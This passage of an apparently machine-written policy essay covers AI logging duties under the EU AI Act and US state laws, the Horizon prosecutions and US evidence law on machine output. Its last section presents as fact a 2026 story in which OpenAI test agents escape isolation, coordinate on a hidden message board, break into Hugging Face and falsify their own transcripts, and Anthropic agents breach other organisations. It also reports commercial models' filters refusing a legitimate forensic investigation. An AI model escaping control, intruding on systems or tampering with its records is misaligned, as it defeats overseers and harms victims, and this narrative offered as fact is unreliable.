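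The gap is smaller where the Commission's AI Office is in charge. An amendment this July gave the office sole charge of most systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendment, the office can fine these companies for breaching any applicable provision. It can also appoint independent experts, inspect company premises, and order companies to retain data. During an inspection, its officials may ask the company's staff for explanations and record the answers.

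That is the closest the Act comes to requiring testimony. If the answers are wrong or incomplete, the office can make the company pay up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day until it corrects them. Because the company pays, an employee who misled the inspectors would have less to fear than a witness who committed perjury.

### What applies in December 2026

The July amendment also postponed the high-risk rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) blames delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Many web pages still give August 2026 as the starting date, including one of the European Commission's own collections of answers. The position is now as follows:

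| Duty under the AI Act | Who owes it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a high-risk system able to log events (Article 12) | Provider | Starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| Keep the logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | Same dates |
| Report serious incidents involving high-risk systems (Article 73) | Provider | In force since 2 August 2026, but probably covers no system yet |
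| Report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | Provider of the model | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| Avoid misleading an authority that requests information (Articles 99 and 101) | The company that replies | In force |

The amendment did not postpone Article 73, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful that any provider has to file such a report today. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not list high-risk systems among the areas where enforcement began in August.

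The duty that matters now applies to general-purpose models that the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", which include the most powerful ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines that match the voluntary code for these models: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information.

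Even after December 2027, many high-risk systems may be exempt from the logging duty, because the Act will apply to those already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the rules start. A lender that deployed a loan-assessment system in November 2027 and left its design unchanged might never have to keep a log under the Act. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. Companies also often replace the models behind their AI agents, and regulators may well treat a new model as a significant change.

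Technical standards should eventually make Article 12 less vague. European standards bodies have been working on a standard that covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging alone. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the standards will set out how providers can comply once the EU's Official Journal has published their details. Until then, each provider must decide for itself which events are "relevant".

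### California and New York

The two main US state laws cover fewer companies and much rarer events. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with the most computing power. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the law's duties to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state.

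These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk by thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer must also report a model that, outside a test, deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The agent's deletion of PocketOS's database would have fallen far short of all these definitions.

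New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then replaced its text with a version much closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with California's 15 days. According to PolicyRisk, the 72 hours run from when the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident occurred. Both states allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

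When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose an engineer has good reason to believe at noon on Tuesday 1 June 2027 that an incident has occurred, and her team confirms it a week later. New York's deadline is noon on Friday 4 June. California's 15-day period runs from discovery, so a developer might claim that it started with the confirmation and ends on 23 June.

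Both laws also forbid frontier developers from making false or misleading statements. California's ban covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Unlike the EU's rule, it covers statements to the public as well as to officials. But a developer that gave a customer a false explanation of a leaked email would not break it.

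California's maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Each state's attorney general can seek these penalties from large developers, but injured people cannot sue under the New York law. Neither state requires a developer to log what its agents do.

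### The leaked email

An agent that answers billing queries falls outside the eight areas in Annex III. The Commission confirms in its answers that the Act has no separate category for AI agents and places no requirements on systems outside its risk categories. When it first proposed the Act, the Commission estimated that 85 per cent of AI systems would be in this position. The company might have to ensure that Ms Hughes knows she is dealing with an AI system, but the Act would not require it to log the email, even in 2028.

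The result would be different if the agent had decided whether Ms Hughes could get credit. Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider and deployer would have to keep logs, and Ms Hughes could ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision. A leak might count as a serious incident, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) imposes far more duties concerning the email itself. A company that leaks personal data must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company must also keep its own record of the facts, effects and remedy. But it has to tell the affected person only if the risk to her is high. A company might well decide that sending one customer's address and balance to a single stranger is not a high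 risk, in which case customer 5316 may never hear about it.

If she does find out, she can ask to see the data the company holds about her, which may include part of the log. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a Finnish bank employee, also a customer of the bank, who wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his data. The court held that he was entitled to know when and why they had looked, but not normally their names. By the same reasoning, customer 5316 could learn that the company's agent opened her record at 10:02:15 to answer someone else's query, but she might not learn who operator 17 was.

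In the United States she could have less legal protection, because state data breach laws generally apply to particular kinds of information, such as a name together with a Social Security number. A leaked address and balance often would not qualify.

### Flight recorders and car recorders

Aviation law decides much more in advance. Newer US airliners must record at least 88 specified measurements, including airspeed, altitude and the position of the controls, so investigators know what data to expect. After an accident, the airline must preserve the recorders until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody. The board is independent of the airline and the manufacturer, although their engineers assist the investigation under its direction. It must not release the cockpit voice recording to the public, but it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts.

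Even this system can lose evidence. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the accident. Congress passed a law that year requiring 25-hour recorders. Four bolts that should have held the panel were also missing, and Boeing had no record of the work during which its staff removed them. NTSB investigators had to interview factory workers to find out what had happened.

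Self-driving cars have a simpler recorder. A United Nations regulation for systems that keep a car in its motorway lane requires the car to record each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. Police and insurers can use this record to establish whether the person or the system was driving, which is the first thing they need to know, but not why the system braked. A similar record for email agents could contain only the text a person approved, who that person was, and the text the agent sent.

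German law also sets a period for keeping such data, normally six months, as in the AI Act, but three years if the car was in an accident. The car's keeper must arrange for the data to be given to anyone who needs it for a legal claim arising from that accident. The AI Act has no longer period for accidents and no duty to give claimants the data, although the AI Office can order a company it supervises to retain data.

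| Record | Who holds it | Who may read it | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner's recorders | The airline, until investigators take them | Investigators; the public may get a partial transcript | A state body independent of the airline |
| Automated car's recorder in Germany | The car's keeper | Authorities, and people with a claim from the accident | Police and insurers |
| High-risk AI system's log in the EU | Provider and deployer | Authorities on request | The provider; authorities may also do so |

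The situation in the last row resembles that of Cruise, which held the recordings of its own crash. An authority under the AI Act can demand the log, but by then the provider may have had sole control of it for up to 15 days. Independent custody for every agent would be prohibitively expensive. It seems reasonable to require independent custody after a death, as aviation does, and to let the injured person obtain the relevant entries in less serious cases, as Germany does.

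### Keeping records and protecting personal data

Customer 5316's data could also leak from the full log of the email, which may hold her whole record if it copies what the agent read. The log also monitors operator 17 closely enough to show that she spent eleven seconds on an approval.

The AI Act leaves data protection law intact, so a company must keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. Customer 5316 could ask the company to erase her details. If the agent were high-risk, the company could reply that the Act required it to keep the log. Since the agent isn't high-risk, the company would have to rely on another ground, such as needing the entries to defend a legal claim. A company that voluntarily keeps a good log may therefore have a weaker legal basis for keeping it than one that is required to.

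People may also want their data deleted when someone else wants it as evidence. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete, because news publishers suing the company wanted them. That duty ended in September.

Sharif's format, which keeps a hash in the log and the text elsewhere, solves part of the problem, because the company can delete the text and the chain of entries will still pass its checks. But someone may be able to recover the deleted text from the hash alone. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can hash them all within minutes to find the match. Engineers can prevent this by adding a long random value, stored separately, to the number before hashing it. Once the company deletes both the text and the random value, though, it can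 no longer prove what the email disclosed.

A better compromise is probably to keep some entries longer than others. The company could keep the times, record numbers and approvals for several years, and delete the full text after six months unless somebody complains. A complaint should stop the deletion automatically, because a company that has just learned of a mistake has a reason to let the text be deleted.

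### Logs that nobody reads

Some critics expect these duties to produce paperwork that no employee will read. If the company's agent sends 10,000 emails a month and each produces eight log entries, the log grows by 80,000 entries a month. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most mid-sized companies have a policy on how long to keep records, but often cannot prove that it covers their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. They also tend to offer an organisation chart as evidence of human oversight, when they need a named reviewer with the authority to step in.

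The objection is right about the policies but weaker about the logs. Cockpit recorders are worth fitting even if nobody listens to every recording. An unread log can still deter an operator from lying, as long as she thinks someone would open it after a complaint. Software can also do the routine reading. Airlines already run data from ordinary flights through programs that look for unsafe approaches, and a company could screen its agent's log the same way.

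A log that nobody can retrieve has none of these benefits, and a regulator can easily test whether a log is retrievable. An inspector could pick an email the agent wrote five months ago and give an employee outside the team an hour to find out what the agent had read before writing it and who had approved it.

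## Machine records in court and the people who speak for them

If customer 5316 sued the company over the leaked email, the company's lawyers would probably give the judge a printout of the log and call an employee to explain it. The judge would have to decide how much to trust the log and the employee's testimony.

Courts in England and Wales start by assuming that a computer was working properly. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, from Bentham's Gaze, explains that this is a "rebuttable presumption", which a court accepts until somebody shows why it is wrong. The Post Office benefited from this presumption for about 15 years while prosecuting people based on faulty accounts.

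### The Horizon prosecutions

Subpostmasters run most British post offices as small businesses under contract. In 1999 the Post Office began moving their accounts onto Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. If Horizon showed more cash than a branch held, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to make up the difference.

Jo Hamilton ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire. When Horizon showed that she was about £2,000 short, she rang the helpline, followed the instructions and watched the shortfall double. The Post Office later charged her with stealing £36,000, although its investigator had found no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid prison, and the Post Office dropped the theft charge on condition that she repaid the money and did not blame Horizon.

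Before Horizon, courts convicted an average of six subpostmasters or their staff a year. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* puts the later increase at 766 per cent, which would mean about 52 a year. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* gives a figure of 736, but counts only people the Post Office itself prosecuted, and other authorities brought the rest of the cases.

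Such a jump could have meant that Horizon was exposing thefts that paper accounts had hidden, or that many of the shortfalls did not exist, which was possible even if Horizon had been extremely reliable. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software creates a false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances, or 12 times a year. If six subpostmasters a year really steal, two thirds of the shortfalls are false, even though the software is right 99.99 per cent of the time. The number of branches and the error rate are invented, but they show how a court could convict wrongly by relying on the correct belief that a computer usually works.

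### The people who vouched for Horizon

Juries could also hear expert testimony in addition to relying on the presumption. In 2010 the Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, for stealing about £74,000, and called a Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, as an expert witness. The judge told the jury there was no direct evidence of her taking any money. He asked whether they accepted that Horizon was a tried and tested system, in use at thousands of post offices. They convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

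Shortly before the trial, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office had discussed a fault that had put the accounts of about 60 branches out of balance. They warned in their notes that it could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. Jenkins had written a description of the fault, which the Post Office's lawyers received days before the trial but did not give to Misra's lawyers. The fault was in a newer version of Horizon than the one behind her alleged losses, so it would not have explained them. It would still have helped her lawyers question the system's reliability.

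In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that Jenkins had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of, and that it should not use him as an expert again. The Post Office did not tell the people it had convicted, whose lawyers first saw the advice in 2020. Jenkins told a public inquiry in 2024 that he had not understood an expert's duties to the court.

Other witnesses knew less and so had less to hide. Fujitsu employees who retrieved records for prosecutions signed statements with the same standard paragraphs about the integrity of the data. One of them repeated this wording in a High Court case in 2019 and denied that there was a "Fujitsu party line". The judge, Peter Fraser, found that there plainly was one and that the witness had tried to mislead him.

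Sparrow and Flenady would want a person to vouch for Horizon's figures, and in a sense these witnesses did. But a witness who signs a paragraph someone else wrote adds nothing to the printout, and jurors may wrongly assume she has checked it. Jenkins posed a different problem because he knew a great deal about Horizon but left things out. Misra's lawyers needed Fujitsu's records of known faults, as well as the chance to question him, to expose what was missing.

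### The 2019 judgment and the overturned convictions

The High Court case began when 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. In December 2019 the Post Office agreed to pay £57.75 million, most of which went on the costs of the case. Fraser published his judgment on Horizon a few days later. He found that faults in the software could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. Fraser was so worried about the evidence Fujitsu employees had given in earlier trials that he referred it to the Director of Public Prosecutions.

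A tamper-evident log might have exposed the remote changes, but it would have preserved a false balance that the software had calculated by itself.

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's and Misra's. It held that the Post Office had in effect required defendants to prove that no money was missing while withholding the documents they needed. infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal* quotes the court's conclusion that the defendants were "inevitably unable to discharge that improper burden". The court also recognised that each conviction helped secure later ones by making Horizon look more reliable to the next jury.

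Separate appeals were slow, and by early 2024 the courts had overturned only about 100 convictions. That January, an ITV drama about the scandal caused a public outcry, and in May Parliament passed an Act that quashed hundreds more at once. Scotland passed its own law.

The Act left out people whom the government's benefits department had prosecuted. The department's review of these prosecutions, which number about 100, was still progressing slowly in July, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). It is also unclear whether the lawyers who prosecuted subpostmasters will have to answer for it. Rose (2026), in *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers*, reports that the board advising on Horizon compensation is concerned that the regulators may lack the powers to investigate them.

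### Who should have to prove that a computer worked

English criminal courts once required anyone who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. In 1995, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, asked for views on changing this rule. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office's lawyers supported the change because they found the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint".

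According to the Law Gazette, the Commission decided that section 69 served "no useful purpose" and that a presumption of proper functioning would work fairly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the repeal took effect the following year, as Horizon was spreading across the country.

The old rule, section 69, was easier to satisfy than it sounds. In a 1992 shoplifting case that depended on till rolls from a Marks & Spencer store, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills and the central computer had been working. She was familiar with the system but was not a computer expert, and the Lords said she didn't need to be. If section 69 had survived, a standard paragraph from a Fujitsu employee might well have satisfied it.

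The government reviewed the presumption in 2025. According to the New Law Journal, it believed the convictions resulted from the Post Office's deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, so a different presumption would not necessarily have prevented them. infolaw calls the argument about disclosure partly true. Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon and did not get what they needed.

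But the presumption makes it easier to refuse such requests. A defendant needs evidence of a fault to challenge the computer, and the best evidence is in the operator's records. If she has to show a fault before she can see those records, she may never be able to show it. Hamilton told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove that the computer was working.

Applying that to every device would be expensive. Many prosecutions use thousands of text messages, and nobody usually doubts that the phone stored them correctly. The Ministry of Justice has therefore suggested treating messages and social media posts differently from evidence that software itself generates. A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented subpostmasters, has proposed that prosecutors first disclose a system's known faults, audits and history of changes,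 and have to prove that the system was reliable only if those documents raise real doubts. That order seems sensible because Misra lacked a list of known faults, and any well-run company should already have one.

Reform has been slow even though hardly anyone defends the present rule. The ministry opened its review, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, in January 2025. In February 2026, in an exchange with the minister Lord Stockwood, Baroness Brinton told the House of Lords that everyone in a debate the day before, including the minister, had agreed that the presumption must change (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Debates between Lord Stockwood and Baroness Brinton*). A month later another peer complained that the government's bill on victims and courts would leave this "absurdity" in place (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Keir Starmer's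 government, which began the review, has since left office, and no new rule appears to have followed.

### The right to question the analyst

American law partly addresses the problem of a witness who only repeats what a laboratory found. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives a criminal defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him. The Supreme Court has applied this right to forensic reports in three main cases.

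In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors submitted sworn certificates stating that some bags of powder contained cocaine, but called none of the analysts who had tested them. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the analysts were witnesses, so the defendant was entitled to question them. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that cross-examination could expose incompetent analysts as well as dishonest ones, in reply to Massachusetts's argument that scientific tests were neutral and reliable. The dissenting justices asked how many of the people who handle a sample would now have to testify.

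Two years later, in *Bullcoming v. New Mexico*, the analyst who had measured a driver's blood alcohol was on unpaid leave, so the laboratory sent a colleague who had neither done nor watched the test to testify about the report. The state argued that the analyst had merely copied a number from a machine. The Court disagreed, again by five to four, because the analyst had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal unbroken, that it was the driver's, and that he had followed the correct procedure. The colleague could not answer questions about any of this, or about why the analyst was on leave.

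In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), an expert testified in place of an analyst who had left the laboratory. He gave an opinion that certain substances were illegal drugs and called it his own, but he based it on the analyst's notes. The Court held that if an expert's opinion depends on an absent analyst's statements being true, the prosecution is using those statements to prove what they assert. It left a lower court to decide whether the notes were the kind of formal statement to which the right applies. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), lower courts disagree over whether an expert may still rely on an absent analyst's report without revealing its contents to the jury, though most have said no.

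These rulings would have helped against a witness who relied on a standard paragraph, at least if the defence also had the documents to question him properly. They don't help customer 5316, because a claimant in a civil case has no right of confrontation.

### Statements with no person behind them

In *Bullcoming*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted that the state had not tried to introduce only a machine's results, such as a printout from the instrument, and she left open whether the right to confront an analyst would apply to such results. Several federal appeals courts have decided that a machine's raw results are not a person's statement, so the defendant has no one to confront about them.

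In 2007 one of these courts considered a driver's blood test for alcohol and the drug PCP. Three technicians had run the samples through the equipment, but only the laboratory's director testified. The court allowed this two to one, reasoning that the data came from the machines and that the technicians had made no statement about what was in the blood.

In another case, *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), border agents had arrested a man at night in the desert, and he said he had still been in Mexico. Prosecutors produced a Google Earth satellite image with a marker on the American side, at the coordinates an agent had recorded. The rule against hearsay generally keeps out statements made outside court by people whom the other side can't question, and the federal version covers only statements by a person. The court held that if a person had placed the marker, it would have been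 that person's statement about the location, but the rule did not apply because the program had placed it automatically from the coordinates.

One reason for drawing the line there is that nobody can put a spectrometer under oath or question it. But a prosecutor who wants to avoid awkward questions now has an incentive to replace analysts with software. The defendant would then lose the right to question an analyst because the laboratory had bought better equipment, even if somebody had made a mistake programming it.

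On a literal reading, neither the hearsay rule nor the right of confrontation applies to an AI agent's explanation of its own conduct, because no person has made a statement. If the clerk had written "I matched the two customers by surname" and then left the country, the hearsay rule might keep her note out of a trial, but on this reading it wouldn't keep out the same sentence written by an agent. Furman likewise thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't cover AI output, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The explanation would then avoid both tests because there is no person to question, which also makes it hard to check.

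### Roth's tests for machine witnesses

In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that machines have weaknesses comparable to those of human witnesses. Courts worry that a human witness may be lying, may have misperceived or misremembered something, or may express herself unclearly. Similarly, someone may have designed a program to give false results, as Volkswagen did with the software that disguised its cars' emissions. A program may also rest on bad assumptions, receive the wrong input, or produce an output that people misunderstand. Roth argues that a jury that has to trust a machine's output is relying on the machine's credibility and needs help judging that credibility.

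Cross-examination can't provide that help, and Roth thinks that questioning the programmer is only sometimes a good substitute. A programmer may be able to explain the design of a program without being able to say why it gave a particular answer. Roth therefore looks for other means of testing the machine:

- Rules on how people design and operate it, like the procedures for giving a breath test.
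- Access before the trial, so that the other side can try the program on different inputs and, where necessary, examine its code.
- Evidence of its past errors and of inconsistent results, which lawyers would use as they use a witness's earlier lies.
- A requirement, in some cases, for supporting evidence from another source.

A New York murder case from 2016 shows why the second and third of these matter. Two programs analysed the same tiny sample of mixed DNA. One linked it to the defendant, while the other's result was inconclusive. The judge excluded the first program's result because the state's laboratory had not tested whether the program worked reliably there, and the defendant was later acquitted. A jury that saw only the first program's printout would not have known that the other program's result was inconclusive.

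Roth's approach suits AI agents well. Lawyers could run the agent again with the same customer records and tell the jury how often that model accepts blame for things it did not do. Mao and colleagues' figures for false confessions are the kind of evidence about a witness's character that Roth has in mind. The main drawback is cost. A defendant with a public defender may be entitled to test a program but have nobody who knows how to do it.

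### Proposed Rule 707

US federal courts have considered writing some of these tests into their rules. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's evidence must help the court, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. A judge would check these requirements if an expert used an AI system to conclude that two faces matched. But a police employee with no idea how the system works might press a button and report the match. Furman writes that Rule 702 does not clearly apply to the employee's evidence.

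The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this loophole. It would apply the tests in Rule 702 to a machine's output whenever they would have applied to a human witness who said the same thing. The committee voted eight to one to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, as Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* recounts. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The committee then rewrote it:

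| | Published draft, August 2025 | Revised draft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" evidence | Products of artificial intelligence |
| Expert to explain the system | Not always necessary | Necessary except in exceptional circumstances |
| Warning to the other side | No requirement | Reasonable notice |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that courts accept without proof |

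Supporters include the American College of Trial Lawyers, which argues that AI output often works like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association believe the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases.

Some opponents want judges to wait until there is a problem to solve. The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market law firm, praised the rule's aims but argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that it would probably encourage people to introduce unreliable evidence. A lawyer might see it as permission to proceed without an expert. The revised draft largely addresses this concern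 by normally requiring one.

The committee's *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) includes a more fundamental objection, that the committee should write standards for machines instead of leaving judges to adapt standards for human experts to models and algorithms. Roth takes a similar position, and the note to the revised draft moves partly in that direction. Under the note, judges would consider what records a system keeps and deletes, whether others can reproduce or audit its output, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it. They should also consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

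For the leaked email, the rule would probably treat the log and the agent's explanation differently. An entry recording that the agent sent the email at 10:03:01 is not an expert opinion, so the rule would not cover it. A court would normally expect a software expert to diagnose why the agent used the wrong customer's details, so the rule would probably cover the agent's own diagnosis. The company could not avoid the rule by having operator 17 read that diagnosis aloud, because the rule also applies when a witness without expertise presents the output.

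Horizon would probably fall outside the rule, because the revised draft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and Horizon added up transactions. The rule would therefore do little about ordinary software that miscalculates, which has caused the worst known miscarriage of justice involving computer evidence.

The rule may never take effect. On 7 May 2026 the advisory committee decided to study the revised draft further, and it recommended no action when its parent body, the Standing Committee, met in June. Proskauer says the Standing Committee sent the rule back, but Baker Botts points out that the advisory committee had never submitted it for approval. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the purpose of an October symposium was to consider whether such rules were needed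 at all.

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the advisory committee met in Boston on 15 October and began with a panel on fabricated recordings. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rulemaking project. Even if they revive it, no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years, according to a May estimate in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Until then, a party that offers a machine's output without an expert may need to meet only the ordinary authenticity test, which Furman describes as significantly easier to pass than the reliability test for experts.

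## The 2026 agent intrusions: who could say what happened

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. No person directed them. The leaked email case, by comparison, involved one agent and a log of eight entries. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its past tests and found that its agents had broken into three other organisations.

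The public accounts of these events come from the companies, from investigators they invited in, and from strangers who searched the web. They learned different things at different times:

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent was using an improvised message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | Agents' activity in training |
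| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Agents taking a security test were using such a board | Security alert |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | An internal service was under unauthorised control | Outage, altered settings |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | AI agents had broken in, but not whose | Its own log |
| 20 July | Both companies | The agents were probably OpenAI's | Matching records |
| 24 July | Anthropic | Its agents had broken into three organisations | Stored transcripts |
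| August | Anthropic | There had been a fourth case, in January | Transcripts gathered for outsiders |
| September | Independent researchers | Agents, apparently OpenAI's, had left messages on public websites | Public edits |

### Two halves of one record

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. The disclosure describes an intrusion that spread through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend. The company used AI to turn a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions into a timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It tried commercial models first, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

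The log was good evidence of what the intruder had done, but it did not identify the model behind the attack. Hugging Face suggested it might be a commercial model tricked into misbehaving, or an open one without restrictions. Both guesses were reasonable but wrong. The company had outside forensic specialists to check its work and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, so if it had knowingly given a false account, it could have faced consequences beyond losing its customers' trust.

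According to its technical report, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI staff to agents misbehaving on the company's systems, but they did not at first connect the agents to the intrusion. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its intruder took them, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

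The match was much stronger evidence than either company's records alone, because neither company controlled the other's. It also would have made it hard for OpenAI to deny its part once the two companies had compared records.

### What people at OpenAI already knew

OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, did not mention the warnings of May, June and early July. OpenAI described them in its August report. On 27 June the on-call staff traced a security alert to agents using a message board during a test called ExploitGym, and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Eight days later, after an outage, other responders found that somebody had taken control of an internal service. They repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

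OpenAI writes that on 5 July the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders" in charge of the response. But its on-call staff had known about the board for more than a week, and another team had seen one in May. Cruise's staff had likewise failed to pass on what they knew about the dragging. If courts added up what OpenAI's employees knew, as they did with the Bank of New England, they would find that the company knew.

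The failure to pass on a warning is easy to understand in a large company. The advice of 27 June is harder to assess, because OpenAI gives no reason for it. The staff may have thought the board was harmless, or believed that stopping a test was somebody else's decision. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered a quicker response. It also says that its software for monitoring models' written reasoning was not running on these tests, and that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

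### How the first account changed

The statement of 21 July was labelled as preliminary, and it was right about the main point, that OpenAI's models were responsible. But OpenAI (2026) had to add to it on 28 July. The company had first called the more capable of the two models "pre-release", and now explained that it was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and that agents in other tests had used a few more.

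One sentence in the first version made OpenAI's security look better than the later report supports. After describing how a model had attacked Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had noticed the attack. The August report shows that the alert concerned separate activity on OpenAI's own systems, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The sentence is defensible because the alert did lead OpenAI to the attack, but like Samuel Bronston's answer about the bank account in Zurich, it can mislead.

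Nobody outside OpenAI could fully check the July statement. Hugging Face could confirm what had happened on its own servers, but only OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, the step-by-step records of their reasoning and actions.

### Three outsiders and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI then let outsiders read many of those transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their 91-page analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

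They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285. To estimate how much they were missing, they took a random sample of messages from the agents' board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They could find the author of only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the author could be found for roughly 30 per cent. It then invited them back and supplied many more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time the search found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages, and a likely author for six more.

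METR used the messages to measure how complete the transcripts were. The sparse log of the email had no such check. The extra data also changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

Even the larger set had gaps. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to estimate when each one happened. Technical resets had erased the records of an estimated 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after finding the board. OpenAI had copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents probably gained the power to alter it. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered it, but could not rule it out.

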